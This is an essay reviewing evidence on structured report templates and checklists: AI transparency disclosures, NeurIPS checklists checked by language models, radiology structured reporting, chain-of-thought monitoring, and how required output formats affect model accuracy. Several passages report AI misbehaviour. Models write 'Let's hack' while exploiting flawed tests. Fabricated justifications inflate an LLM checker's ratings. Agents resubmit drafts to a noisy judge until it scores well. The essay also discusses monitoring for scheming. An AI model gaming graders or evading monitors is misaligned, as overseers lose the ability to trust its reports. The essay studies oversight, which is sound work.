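Companies are most open about rules for users and terms of release, which they have legal and commercial reasons to publish. They disclose least about training data, which copyright lawsuits give them a reason to keep quiet about. Competition can't fully explain this pattern, because IBM received every available point for data and computing power.

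Most of the companies reported results without the material outsiders need to check them. All except Midjourney published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, and a score overstates a model's ability if the answers were in that data. Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Most of the companies' system cards and technical reports also left out essential facts about the model.

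The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, changed 36 and kept nine. They had found that companies were earning points for useless answers. For example, a developer could get credit for describing a language model's capability as "text generation". Now it has to say which capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. Some companies did disclose less in 2025, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but didn't disclose them for its 2025 model.

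The index also shows that direct questions can produce new information. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and each company disclosed information for the first time on an average of 16.6 questions. In 2025, the researchers sent every company its provisional scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 questions, and scores rose by almost ten points. Similarly, authors in the *BMJ Open* trial improved their reports after an expert told them exactly what was missing. However, the index researchers did not assign companies at random, and some of the gain came from clearing up misunderstandings.

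But the companies have to be willing to answer. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, with some help from an AI agent. For each company, the agent on average found information that people had missed on 13 questions and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything. The agent did worst on questions about data and computing power, which require careful reading of a few long documents, and best on facts scattered across many web pages.

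### Tighter forms for developers

Model cards are voluntary, and each company decides what to put in them. The European Union has tried to specify more of the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (July 2025), which helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets, among other things, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping this documentation up to date for every general-purpose model they distribute in the EU. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk. Companies have until August 2027 to document models released before August 2025.

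Companies don't have to make the completed form public. Under the rule reproduced in ETO AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, they provide the information when the EU's AI Office asks for it, and businesses that build on a model can also request relevant parts. This may get fuller answers, because a company can tell a regulator things that it wouldn't tell a competitor. But outsiders can't count the empty fields as Liang and colleagues did, so they have little way to judge how well companies comply.

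In the Transparency Index, companies that signed the code scored slightly higher than those that didn't, mainly on questions about how people use models after release. But most of the reports behind these scores date from May and June 2025, before the final code came out, so the difference can't show that the form made companies more open. Companies that were already more open may have been readier to sign.

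A separate European template does produce public documents. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has a field for "model dependencies", where Google states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model and that the later models in its family build on it. Google had received no points for this question in the 2025 index, which assessed Gemini 2.5. Google might have disclosed this about Gemini 3 without the template, but the answer is short and definite enough for a reader to compare with another company's. The field refers readers to the model cards for details of individual models.

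*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes 28 criteria, in six categories, for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. Companies run these tests, but their reports often leave out details that outsiders would need to judge the tests. The criteria cover what a test measures, how the developer ran it, and how the result affected the developer's conclusions. The standard includes examples of good answers, which should show developers how much detail each item requires. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and reviewers can use it to grade a finished one.

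Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's November card shows why such detail matters. The card describes an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult biological tasks, and graders scored every report 3 out of 10 or lower for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its second threshold for chemical and biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have crossed the threshold. A narrative can cover all the evidence in detail and still omit that score. A form with a box for "result that would have changed the decision" would at least make the omission visible.

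It is hard to tell how closely companies follow STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with the standard, but all three were published before STREAM, so their gaps can't count as failures to comply. They do give later audits a baseline. STREAM's first version also covers only one area of risk, so a developer could meet all 28 criteria without disclosing anything like the sandbox incident that Anthropic described in its free-form card.

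### The NeurIPS checklist

The AI conference NeurIPS requires a checklist with every paper. According to the instructions in the submission template of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), authors must answer each question about reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact with "Yes", "No" or "NA", and justify each answer in one or two sentences. The organisers reject papers without a checklist before review. Reviewers take the answers into account, and the final checklist appears with the published paper.

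Authors can usually answer "No" without having their paper rejected, which gives them less reason to lie. The "NA" option is less well designed because it can mean either that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. If a question asks for the spread of results over repeated runs, "NA" is a good answer for a paper that contains only proofs, but it hides what a reviewer needs to know when an experiment was run only once. The justification may resolve the ambiguity for a reader, but a program that counts answers can't distinguish the two meanings.

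The checklist's effect is hard to measure. Every submission has to include it, so there are no papers without it to compare against. Other habits in machine learning, such as releasing code, have also changed over the same period. Judging by the medical trials, the effect is probably small if nobody checks the answers.

Researchers have therefore tried using a language model to check them. In an early test, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) gave GPT-4 sections of 15 papers and asked it to answer 16 of the 18 questions on the 2022 checklist, where they applied. It was right in 86.6% of 119 cases. One graduate student decided the right answers, deferring to each paper's authors where he was less familiar with the details. The score therefore partly measures whether GPT-4 agreed with the authors, who may have been mistaken.

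*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes the larger test, held at NeurIPS in 2024. Authors volunteered 234 papers to an assistant that used a language model to compare their checklist answers with the paper and suggest improvements. Over 70% of the authors who answered a later survey found the assistant useful, and about as many expected to revise their paper or checklist. Some of those who submitted a second draft had made substantial changes in response to specific comments. The most common complaints were that the assistant was inaccurate or too strict.

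These results are encouraging, but authors chose whether to take part, and there was no comparison group. People who volunteer for extra feedback probably care more than most about getting the checklist right. Expecting to revise a paper is also much weaker evidence of benefit than a measured improvement in the revised version.

The researchers also found that fabricated justifications in the checklist were enough to raise the assistant's ratings without any improvement to the paper. The volunteers had no reason to fabricate them, because the assistant's comments were only advice and did not affect whether NeurIPS accepted the paper. They would have a reason if the conference used the ratings to decide which papers to review. A research agent could then try one justification after another until one got a good rating, like Arcadia Impact's agents resubmitting the same draft to a noisy judge.

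## What can a completed template fail to show an overseer?

An overseer has some chance of catching a fabricated justification by comparing it with the logs. But a report can also mislead when the agent has filled in every field truthfully. This happens when the agent makes an error of judgement, such as choosing a poor measure, and then accurately describes the flawed study.

Suppose the agent in the invented study uses another language model to grade the answers as "correct", "false" or "declined". When asked for the date of an event in 1934, the copy trained with the trick replies "probably some time in the 1920s", and the grader counts this as declining. If the trick makes the model vaguer, the number of false answers falls partly because the grader counts some wrong answers as declined. The report accurately gives all three counts, the seeds and the name of the grader, but its conclusion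 may still be wrong.

### Errors that reviewers don't notice

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the AI Security Institute argue that errors like this could become common in AI-written safety research. They assume that the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

A developer deciding whether its next model is safe to deploy can't put the model in a dangerous situation to see what happens, so it relies on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody has to judge what those results imply about the new model, and experts can all get a fuzzy judgment like this wrong together. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Later experiments and theory corrected them, but a developer that wrongly concludes its model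 is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

If people reward research that looks right to them, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the rest. For example, an agent might make 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 90. Training might then eliminate 81 of those 90 and none of the other ten. The agent would make only 19 errors, but reviewers would miss ten of them. Reviewers would also find nine errors where they used to find 90, which may make them trust the agent too much.

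Agents may also make mistakes that people rarely make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they don't measure how often it does. They acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch, which fits the mismatched numbers and unfinished experiments that Lee and colleagues found. Human authors also write to please reviewers, though probably under less pressure than a model whose training depends on approval. How much worse agents are will depend on how much of their training uses human approval rather than results that a program can check.

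### Ten reports with the same flaw

Shared errors are harder to deal with than isolated ones because extra reports seem to confirm them. Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the training trick is useless. Ten agents then test it on ten different models, and all ten report that it works. Each study is certain to give a favourable result if the trick works, and has a 50% chance of giving one through luck if the trick is useless.

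If the studies are independent, ten lucky results in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024. The overseer can then estimate the chance that the trick is useless at about 0.1%.

But all ten studies used the same grader. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its treatment of vague answers makes the trick look good regardless of whether it works. If the grader is sound, a study of a useless trick has a 4 in 9 chance of a lucky result. A single report is exactly as reliable as before, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. But the probability of ten favourable reports on a useless trick is now

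0.1 + 0.9 × (4/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1003

and the chance that the trick is useless is 0.1003 ÷ 1.1003, or about 9%.

| Favourable reports | Chance the trick is useless, if reports are independent | Chance the trick is useless, with one shared grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 22% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

An overseer who treats the ten reports as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 90. Another 90 reports with the same grader would barely change the actual risk, but one favourable study with an unrelated grader would reduce it to about 5%.

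In a much higher-stakes example from Bowkis and colleagues, ten papers suggest that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. They expect such overlaps to be more common in AI research because agents often share weights, training data and the biases of whatever system rewarded them. Human reviewers also share biases. An overseer could ask an agent to choose a few key papers. That would leave fewer overlaps to account for, but the overseer would then depend on the agent's choice.

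### What another field could catch

If a template gave every report fields for the grader, the test data and the starting model, a program could compare all ten in seconds and reveal the shared grader. This is a strong argument for fixed fields, because even a careful reader can't discover the overlap from a single report.

An overseer could also detect missing negative results from a count of the studies started, which the scaffold could fill in. Ten favourable reports out of 20 studies is the number we would expect by chance if the trick were useless.

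An agent can't list an assumption it doesn't know it is making, so a field called "assumptions" will mostly contain the ones that are easy to think of. Comparing reports two at a time may also miss dependence between them, since Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two are correlated.

Errors of judgement are even harder to detect. Before anyone discovers the problem with vague answers, a template might ask whether the agent validated the grader, and the agent might truthfully reply that the grader agreed with human labels on 95% of 200 answers. If few of those answers were vague, the check would have missed the problem. A second agent reviewing the entry may well miss the problem too if it is a copy of the same model.

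A checker that isn't confined to a form might find more problems. Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, could find more problems without its checklist because it could explore more aspects of a study. They call this anecdotal, and they don't say how many extra problems it found or how many were real. A checker free to report anything will naturally report more. They kept the checklist so that they could compare the evaluator's answers with those of human experts. It would be fairly simple to test the idea properly by planting faults in a set of studies and counting the real faults and false alarms reported with and without the checklist.

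### Structured reports in radiology

Radiology offers better evidence on how forms affect expert reports. Radiologists traditionally describe a scan in their own words, but many hospitals now use structured reports with fixed headings or menus. Radiology is a useful comparison for research because a scan may show something nobody asked about. *Structured reporting in radiology* (Nobel, van Geel and Robben, 2021) reviewed 63 studies. Most found some benefit, such as fewer omitted details or more satisfied doctors, but the review rated the overall evidence as weak.

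Structured reports are often much more complete than free-text ones. Weimer, Künzel and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy*, randomly assigned 128 doctors, mostly trainees, to write structured or free-text reports on stored ultrasound images of the head and neck. The structured reports covered 72.4% of the expected items, and the free-text reports covered 20.5%. Their accuracy scores were 77.3% and 12.5%, respectively.

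These accuracy scores don't show that the template helped anyone make a better diagnosis. Doctors earned points for correctly describing healthy structures, so a free-text report that identified the disease but didn't mention a normal gland lost points, a problem Weimer and colleagues warn about. Among the structured reports, the correlation between completeness and accuracy was only 0.30, so differences in completeness accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy. An overseer therefore has little reason to think a fuller form is more correct.

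A poor form can even make reports less complete. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, Johnson, Chen and colleagues asked 34 trainee radiologists to report on the same 25 brain scans twice, four months apart. All dictated free text the first time, and 18 built their second reports from standard phrases in a menu. That group's completeness score fell from 68.7 to 54.3 and its accuracy score from 91.5 to 88.7, while both scores rose slightly for those who dictated again.

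In *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (Wake Forest University School of Medicine, 2009), the trainees also watched a video of a senior doctor interpreting the scans, so they knew most of what they needed to report. The software seems to have made it harder to write down. Their most common complaints were that the software was slow and restricted what they could say. The company that made it no longer exists, and a better form might not have had this effect. But the researchers had expected the software to improve the reports, so introducing a form without testing it is risky.

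A good template can save a lot of time. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025), eight trainees and students read 35 chest X-rays in each reporting format. They averaged 88 seconds per X-ray with free text and 37 with a template. Their agreement with an expert panel was almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. When an AI filled in the template first, agreement rose to 0.71 and the time fell to 25 seconds. The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers' changes made its answers worse on average.

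The study scored only a fixed set of findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Missing a fractured rib wouldn't have affected anyone's score, so the similar results don't show whether the template made readers more likely to miss something unexpected. The template also set every item to "none" or "normal" in advance, so an item the reader skipped would look the same as one they had checked and found nothing.

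Preloaded text in report templates causes errors in hospitals. *Structured reporting* (Francis, 2019), a talk by a radiologist at the University of Michigan, gives the example of "no gallstones" in the report of a patient who no longer has a gallbladder. A research template with "no anomalies" as the default entry would have the same weakness. If the field starts blank, the agent at least has to make the claim itself.

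### Noticing what the form doesn't mention

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of errors in radiology to radiologists missing abnormalities that were visible in retrospect. A form can't record what its author didn't see, though it might prompt the author to look.

*Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology* (Bink, Benner and colleagues, 2018) compared structured and free-text reports on the brain scans of 60 patients with tumours. The free-text reports often left out details, and 30% didn't record whether the tumour affected a part of the brain with a critical function such as speech. But the structured reports missed a second, 4.5-millimetre tumour in one patient and a small stroke in another, although the template covered the number of lesions and the type of image that showed the stroke. The free-text reports mentioned both. These two cases contradict the paper's conclusion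 that structured reporting ensured reliable detection of all relevant brain pathologies. The template may not have caused the misses, because one radiologist wrote all the structured reports without the patients' clinical information.

Checklists don't reliably help experts see more. In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* by Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), radiologists who used a checklist while reading chest X-rays scored 0.68 for detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In an earlier study with the same X-rays, radiologists who described their search aloud in their own words had scored 0.75. The researchers suggest that talking followed each radiologist's own way of searching, while the checklist imposed another. However, these were separate studies, and the radiologists had to look away from the X-ray to use the checklist. In *The Influence of a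 Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) avoided that problem with a spoken checklist. Even so, radiologists were more reluctant to report other abnormalities when the researchers had added a small lump to the image.

Beginners may benefit more from a checklist. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly gave a checklist to 20 of 40 students. On X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9%. The groups did not clearly differ on X-rays with one abnormality, but the test included only three of these. Seven of the students with the checklist thought it was incomplete, and some worried that it could mislead them. For instance, a student who reads "rib fractures" might forget to look for other rib problems.

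To address this, many templates end with a question such as "Did you notice anything else?" Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tested a similar idea on people with no medical training. Participants memorised three pictures and three categories, such as animals, and searched for them among photographs of objects. The categories stood in for the less specific findings that a radiologist should also report. Participants missed 30% of the objects from these categories in the ordinary version of the task, and 35% when the researchers added a separate question about the categories. They answered the question quickly, and seem to have done most of their searching before they reached it.

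Participants missed only about 18% of targets when they had to answer "yes" or "no" for each of the six categories, but each display took an average of 8.5 seconds, much longer than before. The checklist may not explain all of the improvement, because targets appeared in 18% of displays in this experiment and 10% in the others, and people miss common targets less often. The checklist also named every category. A template's writer can't name a discovery nobody has foreseen, and people will probably answer an "anything else?" box with a quick "no".

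### What free-form reasoning can reveal

An agent's chain of thought may mention something that the template has no field for. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this text is useful to overseers. First, models need it for difficult tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each piece of text through a fixed series of layers. Results from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the text that the model writes, so if a task needs a long enough sequence of steps, the model has to write some of them down. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

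Developers usually reward only the final answer, so models are under less pressure to make their reasoning look good than their reports. Models that exploit a flaw in a test often write openly in their reasoning that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Reading models' reasoning has also helped researchers notice faulty tests, for example when a bug in the scaffold caused a failure.

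In the invented study, the agent might write in its reasoning that several of the "declined" answers actually name the wrong decade, then decide that this doesn't matter and move on. The template requires only the grader's name, so the remark doesn't appear in the report. An overseer who keeps the reasoning could find the remark and discover the flaw in all ten studies, but the completed forms alone show only ten accurate entries for the same grader.

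The text is still incomplete evidence, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) separates two things an overseer needs to know: whether the text reflects the model's internal computation, and whether a monitor can use it. For checking research, the second is sometimes enough. The remark about wrong decades is a useful lead even if it didn't influence the agent's decision, because the overseer can check it against the answers. But if the agent never mentions a problem, that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

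Tidying up a model's reasoning could make it less useful to an overseer. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to keep its chain of thought short or in a certain style may make the chain of thought a less faithful account of how the model makes decisions. They don't rule out such training, because it might also make models reason more safely. The warning applies mainly to rewarding headings in training, which is a much stronger intervention than asking for them in a prompt. Showing the reasoning to users could also make it less useful if developers then felt pressure to make it look safe.

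Outside overseers often can't see the original text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only summaries. Anthropic offers settings for the full text, a summary or neither. Google shows the full text in its own console but withholds it from programs that use the model. A summary may omit the remark about wrong decades for the same reason the agent's report did, because the model writing it didn't treat the remark as important.

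## Does requiring a format make language models reason worse?

In the example of the ten reports, the form left out part of the agents' reasoning but did not harm it. If an agent has to write in fixed fields while it is still working something out, though, the fields may lead it to a worse answer. Researchers have mostly tested this on short questions with known answers, and results have ranged from severe losses to small gains.

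### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Most of the tests use JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read. A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt, and the model usually complies but sometimes leaves out a bracket or a field. The developer can also enforce the format with constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break it.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

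new probability of t = p(t) · v(t) ÷ Σ p(s) · v(s)

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, given the text so far, and v(t) is 1 if t fits the format at that point and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers every token s in the vocabulary.

This can change what the model reports. Take the "effect" field in the invented study, which accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Suppose that, left alone, the model would start with "yes" 60% of the time, but 99 times in 100 it would continue with "but only for questions about dates". It would start with "unclear" the other 40% of the time, and nine times in ten it would stop there. The software looks only at the next token, so it accepts "yes" and then blocks the qualification. The form therefore shows a plain "yes" 60% of the time. If the model wrote freely and the developer kept only the answers that happened to fit the form, the share of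 "yes" would be

(0.6 × 0.01) ÷ (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 1.6%

According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), some decoding methods approximate this second figure because calculating it exactly takes too much computation.

The same paper gives a formula for the format tax:

format tax = performance with free-form output − performance with a required format

For example, the small model Qwen3 8B solved 84.0% of a set of competition mathematics problems in free prose. When the prompt asked for JSON, its score fell by 9.1 points, which is its format tax.

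### Answering before reasoning

A required format is most likely to make a model reason worse when the answer comes before the reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo lists of names and asked it to join their last letters. They used JSON mode, which is meant to guarantee valid JSON. In every reply, the model put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it could only use the second to justify an answer it had already given.

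A form with no reasoning field has the same effect. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 hard competition problems. GPT-4o solved 56% in free prose, 17% when the form had only an answer field, and 59% when the form also had a reasoning field. Accuracy didn't drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the answer-only form, perhaps because the prompt requested the format but nothing enforced it, so the models could still write out their reasoning before the JSON.

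*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of loss is probably unavoidable for some problems. If the format permits only "yes" or "no", the model can't write down any steps and has to solve the whole problem in a single pass through its layers. A single pass can't always determine whether an arbitrarily large network of one-way roads contains a route from one point to another. (The proof assumes that the problem classes TC⁰ and NL are different, as most theorists believe.) A model that can write down intermediate steps could follow the roads one at a time. In principle, a suitable model can carry out any step-by-step computation this way, using a number of tokens proportional to the number of steps.

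The remedy is to make room for reasoning in the format itself. Banerjee and colleagues replace G, the set of rules for a valid answer, with RG, where R stands for a stretch of reasoning that comes before the answer. Their impossibility result covers only formats with a finite list of possible outputs, so it can't explain why a model might reason worse with a JSON form that starts with a free-text reasoning field.

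### The dispute over prompts and parsers

Tam and colleagues tested forms that did have a reasoning field and still found large losses. The table gives their results for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, averaged over several prompt wordings.

| Model | Free text | JSON, any fields | JSON, specified fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
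| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Broken JSON caused some of this drop. Tam and colleagues report parsing errors in 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on these problems and 23% of Llama 3 8B's. But GPT-3.5 Turbo still lost 27 points, even though only about 0.1% of its replies had such errors. When the task was to choose from a list, JSON mode often did as well as free text or better. It considerably improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's choices among 49 possible diseases, probably because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list.

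Kurt argued in *Say What You Mean* that the losses came from bad experiments. He has a commercial interest in the answer because he works at .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. But his main objections are easy to check. One of the JSON prompts told the model "You must use the tool" without naming a tool, listing the fields or mentioning JSON, so even a person wouldn't have known what to write.

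He also criticized the use of a second language model to extract the final answers. On one set of recorded free-text replies, accuracy was 35% with a strict text-matching rule, 57% with the AI parser and 61% with a looser rule that Kurt wrote by hand. The extraction method often affects scores in such tests. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three extraction rules to the same set of replies and got scores from 55% to 90%.

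Kurt then reran three of the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and a form that put reasoning first. Enforcing the structure slightly improved all three scores, from 77% to 78%, from 73% to 77% and from 41% to 44%. These gains are too small to show much. The second, on the last-letter task, amounts to only six of 150 questions. The 73% on that task also came from a prompt that asked for JSON without enforcing it, so the comparison shows that enforcement did no harm once the model was already trying to write JSON, but not whether asking for JSON lowered the score. Still, Kurt's reruns make it unlikely that structure alone caused the collapse in the original results for this model.

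In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to settle the question with more careful comparisons. They gave GPT-4o eight tasks in free text and in three structured formats, with matching reasoning and answer fields in each. They also varied the instructions to separate the effect of the wording from that of the format. The format had no statistically significant effect in 43 of 48 settings.

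Yuan and colleagues tested only 24 combinations of task and format, but judged each at two levels of significance. The effect of format was significant in two combinations at the 5% level and three at the 10% level, while chance alone would produce about one and two. One of the three effects was an improvement. So there is hardly any sign that requiring a format made GPT-4o less accurate on these tasks, although the study could have missed some fairly large effects. In one task, a rise in accuracy from 25% to 33% with JSON wasn't significant. Several of the tasks were also easy for GPT-4o, which scored about 95% or more on them in free text. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, performed well in every format. Smaller models were more sensitive to format, with effects in 7 of 24 settings.

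### Is it the request or the decoder?

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick ran a larger experiment in April 2026. They tested ten models, six of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them), on mathematics, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For each format, they compared three kinds of answers: free-form answers, answers where the prompt only requested the format, and answers where constrained decoding also enforced it.

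The 144 comparisons with free-form output cover six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks, four formats and two ways of imposing each format. Accuracy was significantly lower with a required format in 72 comparisons and significantly higher in four. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results on average, split evenly between lower and higher. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points.

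| Model | Format requested | Format also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B (open) | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B (open) | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B (open) | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (open) | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

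For the open-weight models, most of the accuracy loss came from requesting a format. Their average accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% when a format was requested and 55.7% when it was also enforced, so the request accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Enforcement raised the share of replies in a valid format from 56% to 92% but did not improve accuracy. These results were surprising because most earlier attempts to fix the problem had tried to improve the decoder.

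Asking for a format may make models reason worse by making them write less. In about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, the structured answer was shorter than the free-form one 71% of the time. Models were most likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one when the format had made the reply much shorter or much longer. This is only a correlation, but it fits the evidence that models need room to reason.

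The last three models in the table did no worse when the prompt merely requested a format, and they did especially well on the logic puzzles. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast made more real reasoning errors on these puzzles in free prose than with a form, which seems to have kept them working through the clues in order. A form helped OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the open models, for a simpler reason. In free form, it guessed quickly on 16% of the puzzles without reasoning, which it couldn't do when the form had a reasoning field to fill.

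However, enforcing a format can sometimes lower accuracy sharply. When constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML for mathematics, its accuracy fell by 59 points, compared with less than three when it was only asked to use XML. It began filling the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It had no such trouble with JSON, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained it to produce JSON but not the other formats. Verma reached the opposite conclusion about what usually lowers accuracy, in a chapter titled "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request".

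The formula for constrained decoding helps explain why the results vary so much. Blocking invalid tokens changes almost nothing if the model was unlikely to write them anyway, and how likely it was depends on the model, the prompt and the format. Across 11 models, Schall and de Melo found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, often performed better with constrained decoding, while instruction-tuned models often performed worse on tasks that required them to generate text.

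Formats can also affect how well a model writes, which matters for agents that produce papers. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick asked for LaTeX, a document format that many scientists use, and had another language model judge the writing. Qwen3 32B's score fell from 56.7% to 49.9%. In case the judge disliked the markup, they also had it score the text with the markup removed, but the score was no better. When the model wrote freely and then converted the text to LaTeX, its score fell by only half a point.

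### Spare capacity and replies that hit the limit

Fan's *Capacity, Not Format*, from June 2026, offers an explanation of why requiring a format makes some models reason worse but not others. Writing valid JSON takes up some of the capacity a model uses to solve the problem, because the model has to keep track of brackets, field names and field order. A model can do both only if it has capacity to spare.

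Fan's JSON form asked for an understanding of the problem, the known values, an approach, a solution with every step verified, and an answer. Its instructions were 1,774 characters long, while the free-form prompt was 82, so a model might do worse just because it had more instructions to follow. To test this, Fan wrote a third prompt that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. These are the results on the 100 hard competition problems, averaged over three runs.

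| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed prose prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost 36.2 points in all. The detailed instructions account for 8.0 of them, which leaves 28.2 for the format. Sonnet's score held steady, though the two models had scored almost the same in free form. Fan cites token counts as evidence that Sonnet had more capacity to spare. On the 77 problems that both models solved, Sonnet's typical solution took 94 tokens and Haiku's took 665.

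But most of Haiku's loss came from a limit on reply length. Fan had limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. Nearly all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% of the replies reached it and accuracy rose to 84.0%, less than five points below the free-form score. That is also higher than the 80.7% Haiku scored with detailed prose, so the 28-point "format" effect arose mainly because the form made Haiku's replies too long for the original limit.

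A token limit can invalidate any test of whether a format worsens reasoning. Verma gave Qwen3 8B the same school mathematics problems, changing only the token limit. The model scored 52% with a limit of 256 tokens and 93% with a limit of 1,024. A format that makes replies longer can therefore appear to worsen reasoning when the only problem is that the token limit is too low.

GPT-4o-mini is better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its replies hit the limit, and raising the limit improved its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. Its score fell by 28 points in total, and about 19 of those remain after allowing for the longer instructions. Larger forms also lowered its score more. In a separate set of runs, it scored 59% in free form, 58% with a light form that had one reasoning field, 47% with a medium form and 36% with the full form.

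Fan's claim that Sonnet is unaffected is less well supported. When Fan later reran the full form on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic was serving the model. This is possible, but a change that harmed only replies in the heaviest format would still be an effect of format.

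Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The model solved 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that JSON lowers accuracy. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the corresponding counts were 17 and 9. The combined result for the two sets is statistically significant, but Fan decided to combine them only after seeing the results. On a third, much harder set, the counts were 41 and 40.

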